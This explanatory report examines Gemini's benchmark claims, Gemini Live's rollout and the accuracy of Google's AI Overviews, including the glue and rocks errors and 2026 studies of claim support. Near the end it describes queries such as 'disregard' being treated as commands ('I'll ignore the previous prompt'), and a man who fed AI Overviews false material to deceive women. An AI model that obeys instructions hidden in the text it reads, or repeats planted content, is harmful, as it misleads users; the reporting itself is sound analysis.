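In this method, the model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the program discards all 32 and uses the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. If the threshold were 60 percent, for example, B would be the final answer if 24 of the 32 attempts chose it. If only 14 did, the program would use the answer produced without written reasoning. Google set the actual threshold for each model using a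 separate set of questions.

The *Gemini* technical report includes results for both models with the same methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, without the fallback | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

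Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of the four methods, the one in Google's headline. It led by 2.7 points with that method, not the 3.6 points on the web page, and trailed by 2.7 points with OpenAI's method. It beat the human experts only with the fallback, by about 0.2 points.

Google did not invent the result or hide the other figures. It had tested GPT-4 with the new method in November 2023, and Gemini benefited more from it. Google also noted on the web page that earlier models had used "different prompting techniques". But it did not mention there that using the same technique for both models would shrink Gemini's lead, or that using OpenAI's would reverse it. The Decoder pointed out in December 2023 that Google had left these numbers off "the big stage".

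The headline score was also a poor guide to what people could use that day. A chatbot normally generates one answer, and generating 32 would cost much more. Bard ran on Gemini Pro, which scored 71.8 percent when given five examples and 79.1 percent with the fallback method and eight attempts.

### When Google shipped live voice and video

Google released Gemini Live, a spoken version of the chatbot, to paying subscribers in August 2024. Tom's Guide's *I just spent 24 hours with Gemini Live* described it as a good addition to the subscription, though "not achieving all its aims just yet". It could not yet watch through a phone's camera, a feature that, according to TechCity, Google had demonstrated in May 2024 as Project Astra.

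The first users got live video more than 15 months after the "Hands-on" video, on 22 March 2025 according to 9to5Google's *Google is still rolling out Astra camera and screen sharing*. Google extended it on 7 April to everyone with a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25 phone, as Sheth (2025) announced in *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*. A footnote advised people to check the responses for accuracy. Engadget's *Gemini live video and screensharing starts rolling out to Pixel 9* described the release as later than expected.

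Early reviewers found that Gemini Live worked but made mistakes. In SlashGear's *Google's Gemini Live Can Now See What You See*, it did a decent job of naming objects in a bathroom and gave accurate help with a video game. When asked how to centre the icons in the Windows taskbar, it found the right setting but also told the reviewer to turn on an unrelated one. Xataka On's *Gemini Live Lets Your Phone See* praised how quickly it identified plants and devices, but reported that it could not identify a computer in a wide shot of a desk and misread some numbers in a puzzle. These are individual reviewers' impressions, so they don't establish an error rate.

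Google has updated the product several times since. In June 2026, Snyder judged that it was "finally useful for everyday queries" (*I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, 2026). In September, Ouyang and Jaganathan presented Google's "most advanced live dialogue models yet" (*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking now powers Gemini Live, according to Li (*Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, 2026).

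Real conversations with Gemini are now nearly as quick as the one in the edited video. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026) measured an average delay of 0.74 seconds when Gemini Live controlled a robot's side of a conversation, though the delay varied widely. *BASE* (2026), a study of talking avatars, found that Gemini 3.8 Live took about 1.24 seconds to start replying, including network delay. Tasks that require outside software take longer. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of such tasks, Gemini Live 3.1 took 3.95 seconds to say its first word. It was the fastest system overall, but it often failed to take its turn to speak.

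Responding without being asked has proved harder. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested voice assistants on video of people doing physical tasks, mostly in silence. A Gemini 2.5 model received one frame per second through Google's live service and spoke only 0.25 times per session on average. Two OpenAI models averaged 0.79 and 0.94. All three rely on software that detects a human voice to trigger a reply, so someone silently playing rock, paper, scissors would usually get no response. Gemini 2.5 is older than the models now in Gemini Live, so the result may not hold for the current product.

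Google's models still could not follow the cup trick in early 2026. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made 100 short videos in which three identical cups or cards change places five times. Gemini 3 Pro found the right one 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. On 65 real recordings of the cup game, it scored 31 percent. It often described the swaps in confident detail but named the wrong cups or invented movements, sometimes when no cup had moved.

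Liu and Lee then trained another model, Molmo2, to write down the object's path before answering, and its accuracy rose above 90 percent. Chen's 2023 prompt had similarly made Gemini record the ball's position after every swap. The study came out before Gemini 4, so it does not show whether Google's current models can follow the cups unaided.

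## Why did AI Overviews recommend glue on pizza and eating rocks?

Within ten days of the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, people had shared answers that told them to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and one that said Barack Obama was a Muslim. All three drew on real web pages. Google's software makes an AI Overview in four steps, and each answer went wrong at a different step.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

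Google first decides automatically whether a query gets an AI Overview, a step called triggering. It says it looks for queries where a summary would add something to the ordinary results, but it doesn't publish its criteria. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and 13.7 percent produced an AI Overview. The share was 64.7 percent for queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", and 9.5 percent for the rest. About half of the queries concerned sports and most were two or three words long, so the rate for everyday searches may be quite different.

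The ranking systems behind ordinary search then retrieve relevant pages. AI Overviews can run several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". The example in Google's guide for website owners is a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds. The extra searches might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds.

A customised Gemini model then writes the answer from the retrieved material. It can combine points from several pages into one paragraph, which saves the reader time but removes most signs of where each point came from, such as the site's name, its design and the tone of the surrounding text.

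Finally, Google attaches links to pages meant to support the answer. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight links per AI Overview. Google describes the answers as backed up by "top web results", but 29.8 percent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Query fan-out could explain part of this gap, because a page that ranks highly for one of the extra searches may not rank highly for the original one.

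### The rocks answer

Someone asked Google "how many rocks should i eat". According to the AI Overview, which Gruber (2024) copied out on his blog, geologists at UC Berkeley recommended "at least one small rock per day" because rocks contain minerals and vitamins important for digestion. The overview also included some people's advice against eating pebbles regularly, since they could get stuck in the large intestine.

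The geologists' advice was a joke from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. Google linked to an excerpt on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, which had posted it because one of the company's advisers appeared in the article's photograph. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) includes the advice to eat a rock a day, its attribution to Berkeley geologists and the claim about digestion. It also suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and ends with people going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. The AI Overview repeated the central claim accurately but left out the absurd details that marked the article as satire.

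In a post on Google's blog at the end of May 2024, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, attributed the answer about eating rocks to a data void. Hardly anyone had asked the question before or written about it seriously. Ranking systems put the best available match first, which in this case was a joke. Reid wrote that the AI Overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

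Google's main failure was therefore triggering an AI Overview for this query at all. Ordinary search had the same shortage of good pages and, as One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) noted, apparently returned the same story. But the ordinary results identified the source more clearly, so Google seemed less confident in the claim.

### The glue answer

The glue answer was a response to the query "cheese not sticking to pizza". Futurism's *In Deep Dish* reported that the AI Overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make it tackier.

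The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the glue suggestion to an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a network of discussion forums. The commenter preferred Elmer's school glue, but wrote that "any glue will work as long as it's non-toxic". According to a report quoted on downes.ca, the comment had only eight upvotes and was in a thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily".

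The web is full of serious advice about pizza, so the glue answer was not the result of a data void. Chirag Shah, a University of Washington professor who studies online search, thought retrieval was at fault. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, he said the post probably looked relevant to the query, but "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right". He added that the step that writes the answer does not check what it receives. The thread's title explains why it looked relevant, but not why Google's system chose that comment from it.

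Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year for access to its content. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, named after the commenter, joked that Google was getting what it paid for. No published evidence connects the payment to AI Overviews' use of this comment. Google did not immediately answer The Daily Dot's questions about how much weight it gave Reddit.

### The Obama answer

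Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google, "How many Muslim presidents has the US had?" It answered, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian, but conspiracy theorists have claimed for years that he is secretly a Muslim.

deHahn (2024), in *Google takes down incorrect AI answer*, got the same result and named two sources. One was a chapter in a book from Oxford University Press, titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" The other was a Wikipedia page on the religion of American presidents, which mentions the conspiracy theory.

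Both pages were relevant and came from reasonably good publishers, so retrieval had mostly worked. The error came when Gemini wrote the answer and turned the question in the chapter's title into a statement. Mitchell said the system had interpreted the chapter as meaning the exact opposite of what its author intended. Google has not said how much of the chapter the model received. If it received little more than the title, the mistake would be easier to understand.

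When deHahn typed the same query without the question mark, the AI Overview gave the correct answer, that the country had never had a Muslim president. The punctuation may have changed which pages the system retrieved. But language models generate text with some randomness, so one pair of searches cannot show that the question mark caused the error.

| | Rocks | Glue | Obama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Satire from The Onion, copied by ResFrac | A joke on Reddit | A book chapter and a Wikipedia page |
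| Did the source make the claim? | Yes, as satire | Yes, as a joke | No |
| Main step that failed | Triggering | Retrieval | Writing |

If Google had compared each answer with its source before showing it, it would have caught the Obama answer but not the rocks and glue answers, because their sources did make those claims. Grounding an answer in a source can even lead a model to repeat a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training, such as the fact that glue is not food. To reject the rocks and glue answers, the system would have had to recognise that their sources were jokes or check the advice against better sources.

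### Does Google's defence hold up?

Reid defended AI Overviews in her post, arguing that many screenshots were fake, the failed queries were rare, the feature was as accurate as an older one, and very few answers broke Google's rules. Jason, a writer at 404 Media, called the post "damage control" in the site's *Behind the Blog*. He objected that Reid blamed users and the media and made huge claims without publishing anything to support them.

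Some of the screenshots were fake. Reid said that AI Overviews had never given the dangerous answers shown in posts about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Even a critical article, Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, accepted that many of the most popular screenshots were fake. However, its writer, Casey Newton, had seen an AI Overview recommend eating one to three rocks a day. Gizmodo's reporters received the glue and Obama answers themselves, according to an article on Quartz. Reid also acknowledged the rocks and glue answers in her post, so the fakes do not cast doubt on those two. She advised readers to check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves, but this works only if Google has not already removed the answer.

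Reid's claim that the queries were uncommon is convincing for the rocks question. She wrote that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread, and pointed readers to Google Trends, a public tool that shows how often people search for a term. Newton agreed that some queries were odd, such as one about using gasoline to make spaghetti. But he argued that questions about how to make cheese stick to pizza or the religion of American presidents were straightforward uses of Google, and that the older search engine had handled such queries well. 404 Media likewise called the pizza query "a basic cooking question".

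Rare queries can also add up to many searches. A million different unusual questions, typed ten times each, would make 10 million searches. Reid wrote that AI Overviews had encouraged people to ask longer and more complex questions. Longer questions are less likely to be repeated word for word.

Reid compared AI Overviews with an older feature, featured snippets, which are extracts from web pages that Google shows with a link in ordinary search. She wrote that Google's tests had found the two about equally accurate. She gave no error rate for either and did not describe the queries or how Google judged the answers, so outsiders could not check the claim. Later measurements by independent researchers give a better idea of how accurate AI Overviews are.

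Even if the two features were equally accurate, AI Overviews would be more misleading because they rewrite their sources in the same calm style, whether those are textbooks or jokes. A featured snippet quotes its source, so an extract from the Reddit comment would have kept the commenter's praise for school glue, and an extract with the title of the Obama chapter would have kept the question mark.

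Reid also reported that Google had found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Google counts an answer as a policy violation if it is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden, so the figure leaves out most wrong answers. MIT Technology Review mentioned a wrong answer that is unlikely to hurt anyone, an AI Overview that said President Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, had earned university degrees between 1947 and 2012.

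Reid's figure counts policy violations, so it doesn't measure how often AI Overviews are wrong. Suppose Google examined the answers to 7 million different queries and found one obscene answer and 700,000 with wrong dates. One in ten answers would be wrong, but the violation rate would be one in 7 million, the same as if every date were right.

Google's figure for policy violations is also limited as a measure of harmful answers. It counts unique queries, so a query that a million people typed counts once, and it includes only the violations that Google found. Some false answers do count as violations, since Google told deHahn that the Obama answer had violated its policies. Reid did not say whether the glue answer had.

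### What Google changed

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in the two weeks or so after the launch. Reid described several of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview
- less satire and humour in the answers
- less user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could lead to misleading advice
- fewer AI Overviews for kinds of queries where they had not proved helpful
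- additional restrictions on health queries

Most of these changes keep bad material away from the model or stop an AI Overview from appearing. They would help prevent answers like those about rocks and glue, but would do little about the Obama answer, whose sources were neither satire nor forum posts. Reid's only stated remedies for misread pages were unspecified improvements to Google's algorithms and the removal of answers that broke its policies. Suzan Verberne, a Leiden University professor who works on language technology, suggested to MIT Technology Review that developers could instruct a model to assess the quality of each retrieved document before using it. They could also train it to recognise questions it cannot answer.

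Newton proposed a simpler remedy of removing The Onion from the search engine's news sources. But blocking The Onion's own site would not have been enough, because Google had linked to the copy on ResFrac's site. A filter would have to detect satire wherever someone republished it.

Google seems to have cut back AI Overviews after the launch, but the size of the cut is disputed. BrightEdge, a marketing company that tracks search results, estimated that the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84 percent to 15 percent (Roytburg, 2024, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*). A Google spokesperson said that the estimate did not match Google's data and that BrightEdge had used a narrow, unrepresentative set of queries, but Google did not publish its own figure.

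Any cutback was temporary. Advanced Web Ranking, another company that tracks search results, found AI Overviews on 12.4 percent of the searches it monitored in July 2024 and 60.2 percent in January 2026, according to Actuarial Review's *The Rise (and Perils) of AI Summaries in Search Engine Results*. Xu and colleagues measured 13.7 percent a few months later, which is consistent with this growth because they used trending queries, most of them very short.

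Their data also suggest how the restrictions work now. Only 14.2 percent of the links in AI Overviews went to platforms with user-generated content, compared with 41.4 percent of first-page results for the same queries, and Reddit supplied less than 1 percent of the links. A limit on such content would produce this pattern, but no comparable measurement exists from before May 2024. The limits on health queries are harder to see, because AI Overviews appeared for 26.6 percent of those queries, almost twice the overall rate, although the sample included only 278 of them.

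The glue answer came back within weeks. Roytburg wrote that The Verge had asked Google how much glue to add to pizza and received the same advice, this time with a link to a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Journalists had created many new pages containing the words "pizza" and "glue", and the system was now using one of them as a source. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared.

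### Similar errors in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 people found that Google would confidently explain an invented saying if they typed it in with the word "meaning" (Android Authority, *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?*, 2025). The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported the AI Overview's explanation, which was that you cannot trick someone a second time after tricking them once. The software blogger Willison (2025) made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got the explanation that a harmless person cannot stop a large, destructive event.

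Invented sayings are more extreme data voids than the rocks question, which had one page to copy. No page could explain a newly invented saying, so the model generated an explanation itself. The explanations are reasonable guesses at what the sayings might mean if people used them, but AI Overviews falsely presented the sayings as real, with established meanings. Reid had written that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, but this was hallucination, and it happened 11 months after she announced better detection of nonsensical queries.

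People can also fill a data void on purpose. The FBI says an Oregon man used AI Overviews fed with false material to convince women that he was a professional American football player (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

In May 2025 AI Overviews also misread sources again, giving wrong answers to the question "Is it 2025?" BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) describes one case in which the AI Overview said the year was 2024 and cited a Wikipedia article whose opening gave 2025 as the current year. As with the Obama answer, the system had found a suitable page and contradicted it. Google corrected the answer within two days of the first report, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025), and said it was working on an update for "this type of issue".

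A similar mistake appeared the following January. When asked whether 2027 was next year, an AI Overview replied that "next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027". Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, reported that the error had lasted more than a week. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also began with the wrong answer but corrected themselves in the same reply. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly when Landymore asked it directly. Google therefore already had a model that could answer the question, though a single try doesn't show how reliably.

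Other errors in 2026 came more from misread queries than from poor sources. In May, people who searched for "disregard", presumably to find its definition, got the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found the same problem with "ignore", "forget" and "remember". A language model receives its instructions and the user's query as one stream of text, so it can treat a word someone wants to look up as a command. Google said that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon.

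Later that month, an AI Overview stated that "Google" contains two Ps. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reports getting the same answer, and also that an AI Overview said "enigmatic" contains one R, then correctly spelled the word without any. Language models have long been bad at counting letters because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Finding better web pages would not help much, since few people have written about how many Ps are in "Google".

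## How accurate are AI Overviews in 2026, and do their sources back them up?

People share AI Overviews that are funny or alarming, so the famous mistakes are a poor guide to how often the feature is wrong. Two studies from the spring of 2026 tested the feature on thousands of queries. The startup Oumi, working for The New York Times, tested whether AI Overviews gave the right answer and whether the linked pages supported it. Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, tested only whether the linked pages supported the answers, but on a much wider range of searches.

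Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* states that AI Overviews "include links to web content that supports the information presented". Reid's claim that the overviews rarely hallucinate also depends on this support.

### The Oumi analysis

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI put together to test language models. Each question, such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum, has a single answer, so a grader can mark a response right or wrong. The questions are hard because OpenAI chose ones that at least one AI model had failed in an earlier screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. OpenAI also designed the test for models without internet access, whereas AI Overviews can look up the answers.

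*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview if one appeared, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It then downloaded the linked pages and found the passages the links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each answer with the benchmark's answer. HallOumi++, Oumi's hallucination-detection model, checked every claim in the AI Overview against the linked passages.

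Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. According to the newspaper's article, as excerpted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, Google used these models for "the most complex questions", so other models may have answered some of the easier ones.

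GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question, so an AI Overview could pass while getting something else wrong. In one case from Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

Google got several answers wrong by misreading pages. Asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, it said there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Its answer to a question about Bob Marley, 1987 instead of 1986, had weaker sources: a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that did not agree with one another.

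### Did the sources get worse at supporting the answers?

The Decoder and Search Engine Land both reported that correct answers had become harder to check, with 37 percent ungrounded in October and 56 percent in February.

Webb's own figures, 37 and 56 percent, are shares of all the answers, including the wrong ones. The last row of the table shows them recalculated as shares of the right answers, so the numbers there are slightly different. Webb's figures come from only 158 questions, those for which Oumi had reliably obtained both an AI Overview and its sources in both rounds.

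| | Gemini 2, 158 questions | Gemini 3, same 158 questions | Gemini 3, 1,609 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Right and fully supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Right, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Ungrounded share of the right answers | 42% | 60% | 57% |

The corrected rise, from 42 to 60 percent, is about as large as the reported one. Even with only 158 questions, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller gain in accuracy on the same questions, from 89 to 94 percent, could be due to chance.

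The wider result for Gemini 3 also covers fewer questions than the headlines implied. Oumi searched for all 4,326 questions, but Webb's breakdown of right and supported answers is based on 1,609. Oumi left out AI Overviews that linked to whole pages instead of specific passages, and those whose linked passages it could not find. The remaining 37 percent are not a random sample, and answers with precise links might well be better supported than the rest.

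Webb suggests that Gemini 3 may hallucinate more, as others have observed in models trained to reason. Longer answers are another possible cause. A model that adds three facts to a correct answer has three more chances to include one that the linked passages don't contain, even if each fact is as likely to be supported as before.

### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the analysis had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark known for errors and did not reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). The spokesperson added that Gemini models "lead the industry in accuracy".

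The objection about AI graders applies to both spring studies, since checking thousands of answers by hand would cost too much. How serious the objection is depends on how often the grader is wrong. Oumi's staff reviewed HallOumi's verdicts on 25 accurate AI Overviews and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. That is encouraging, but 25 answers is a small sample. Oumi also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a service for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's article advertises that service.

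SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. A mistake in the answer key will usually make a correct AI Overview look wrong, so Google's true score could be somewhat higher than 91 percent. Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. But Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. Errors in the key therefore probably account for a few points at most, and they can't easily explain why support for the answers fell.

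Google has a stronger case when it objects to the choice of questions. OpenAI selected them because they were difficult, and few people ask Google about the rivers around Goldsboro. AI Overviews are probably right more than 91 percent of the time on common facts, such as the capital of France. But SimpleQA also leaves out many kinds of searches that can go wrong in other ways, including requests for advice like the pizza query, invented sayings and news from the past hour. The 9 percent error rate on SimpleQA applies to hard factual questions, and nobody can convert it into a rate for all searches without knowing how Google does on the others.

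The Decoder also pointed out that Google can give different answers to the same query seconds apart, so one search per question captures only one of those answers. It added that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results, which contain mistakes too.

Reports on the analysis also mentioned a Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28 percent of the time. This was probably Google's checked version of SimpleQA, on which Google published a score of 72.1 percent when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The remaining 27.9 percent includes both wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer. If this is the right test, the model was working from memory. Google says answers written with web search are more accurate than those that rely on the model's knowledge alone, which is consistent with error rates of about 28 percent without search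 and 9 percent with it. The comparison is rough, because the question sets only partly overlap and The Decoder thought Google was probably using a weaker version of Gemini 3 in Search.

### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues avoided artificial questions by using searches that were trending in the United States. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected trending queries in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered them into Google with a fresh browser profile. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an AI Overview, and the researchers examined the claims in those answers.

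A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke each answer into separate factual claims. It split an AI Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for example, into 13 claims about the dates, venues, start times and channels. It then compared every claim with the full text of the linked pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A linked page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
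| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Linked pages disagree with each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A linked page contradicts it | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon (the page described a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
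| Omitted | No linked page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

Xu's team counted the first two labels as supported and the other three as unsupported. By this definition, 11.0 percent of the 98,020 claims were unsupported. The linked pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1 percent of all claims and did not address 7.0 percent.

The definition of support is fairly generous. For the Oscars claim, one source gave 10:30 p.m. as the end of the 2025 ceremony and another said the show usually lasts three and a half hours, so a reader would have had to work out the answer for 2026. But an unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets.

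Two people checked the language model's work on 100 AI Overviews. They found that only 24 of the 1,379 claims it extracted were faulty, but that it had missed another 273 facts, or about one in six. They also judged 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 that used the three labels for unsupported claims. In the other two, the model had been too lenient. Perfect agreement on 20 verdicts doesn't prove that the model is reliable on a label, since a model that was wrong 10 percent of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of getting all 20 right.

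In the data behind the 11 percent figure, sports made up 51 percent of the queries and about 37 percent of the AI Overviews, because many trending searches are about matches and players. The figure might be different for the recipes, symptoms and household repairs that people look up every day.

The researchers also did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim supported only by a video counted as unsupported. Of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 59.9 percent were in answers that linked to at least one such platform. The unsupported share would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent if the missing pages supported every one of these claims, which is a very favourable assumption. One link in seven went to a social or video platform and the typical answer had eight links, so most AI Overviews may have included such a link, whether or not their claims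 had support.

Live information was a third problem. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from data feeds, and the numbers on the weather pages it links to had often changed by the time the researchers' software read them, hours or days later. This is why the sources supported only 48 percent of claims in the Climate category. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their total of claims that the sources contradicted or didn't contain as an upper limit on how many were really unfaithful to the sources.

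### How many answers contain an unsupported claim?

Someone reading an AI Overview sees a whole answer, with about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that at least one was unsupported would be

1 − (1 − 0.11)¹³ ≈ 0.78.

About 78 percent of answers would then contain at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues counted a lower share, 58.1 percent of the 7,491 answers they could check. In the other 3,141 answers, or 41.9 percent, every claim had support.

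The estimate that assumes independence is too high because unsupported claims tend to occur in the same answers. If 100 answers had 13 claims each and 11 percent of the claims were unsupported, there would be 143 unsupported claims. These could fill 11 answers and leave the other 89 with none, or be spread so that every answer had at least one. The real data fall between these extremes. Answers with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 each, compared with about 1.8 if the claims were independent.

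Claims in the same answer tend to fail together because the failures share a cause. A weather forecast may contain a temperature, a wind speed and a chance of rain, all of which the linked page has since updated. If the model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the age, employer and home town wrong. In 205 answers, fewer than half the claims had support, and in 64 none did.

Differences in length also lower the figure. Some AI Overviews made one or two claims, and one made 64. Short answers have few chances to go wrong, so more answers are clean than a calculation based on the average length would predict.

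The 58.1 percent figure is uncertain. Some answers would count as clean if the researchers could read the missing social media pages. Others counted as clean might contain an unsupported fact among the one in six that the language model failed to extract. Many of the flawed answers had only a small flaw, since 61.8 percent of all answers had support for at least nine-tenths of their claims.

### Why the two studies disagree

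Oumi found that the linked passages did not support 33 percent of claims, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. But the two studies had similar results for whole answers.

| | Oumi, with Gemini 3 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Hard factual questions | Trending searches |
| Answers checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per answer | About 3 | About 13 |
| Text used to check the claims | The linked passages | Full linked pages, except social media |
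| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | At least 52% | 58% |
| Wrong answers to the question asked | 9% | Not measured |

The similarity in the second-last row is mostly a coincidence. Oumi's answers had a much higher failure rate per claim but far fewer claims.

Part of the gap between 33 and 11 percent comes from what text each study accepted as evidence. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage on a page. Oumi gave its judge those passages, along with the page's title and address, so a claim would count as unsupported if the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page. Xu's team searched the whole page. Webb acknowledges that Gemini might have used other text from the linked pages, or pages that Google did not show. Oumi's approach is closer to what someone sees after clicking a link, while Xu's is closer to what a patient reader could find.

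The results also depend on the questions asked. For a trending search about last night's match, the model can draw on dozens of new articles, but an obscure fact may appear on only a few pages. The model may then answer from its training data, and that answer could be correct even if the linked pages don't contain it.

The Oumi data also show that support from the linked pages is only a weak sign that an answer is right. The linked passages supported about half the claims in wrong answers and about two-thirds of those in right answers. Some of the supported claims in wrong answers were presumably accurate side facts, but a reader who checks a few of them against the sources could easily conclude that the whole answer is reliable.

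Both studies predate Gemini 4, which now handles the hardest AI Overview questions, so they may understate how good the current system is. Google's models were already improving in the spring. The Decoder noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But a better model won't necessarily produce better-supported answers. In the Oumi comparison, Gemini 3 was more accurate than Gemini 2, but its answers were less well supported.

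### How Google chooses the links

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, guidance for website owners published in November 2026, helps explain how an answer can have eight links and still contain claims that none of them supports. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces its account of the process. Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant and give the model snippets from them. The model writes a response from this material "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step Google calls corroboration. Finally, the systems choose which supporting links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

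If the steps happen in this order, Google adds a link after the model has produced a claim, because the page seems to match it. The model may have found the claim elsewhere. Google may also leave out the page that supports a claim, either for lack of room or to show more variety. This would produce many omitted claims that are true, possibly including the one about Coachella tickets. It would not excuse the 2.7 percent of claims that a linked page contradicts, since the corroboration step is supposed to find pages that agree with the answer.

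Snippets could explain some of the contradictions. A model that receives only two sentences from a long article doesn't receive the qualification in the next paragraph. This could plausibly cause errors like the one about Artemis II, because a short extract about a flight "around" the Moon is easy to mistake for a description of an orbit.

The guidance also covers checks made before Google shows a response and advice for publishers whose work Google has misattributed. A month earlier, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) had announced clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. These changes came after the two studies. Clearer links help readers check a claim only if the linked page contains it.

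### How many wrong answers an hour?

The most widely repeated number from the Oumi analysis was The New York Times' estimate, quoted by beSpacific, that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts from five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 9 percent of those searches produced a wrong answer, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got more than 57 million.

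This assumes that every search shows an AI Overview, but Xu and colleagues measured a rate of 13.7 percent. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million an hour, and 9 percent of those is about 7 million.

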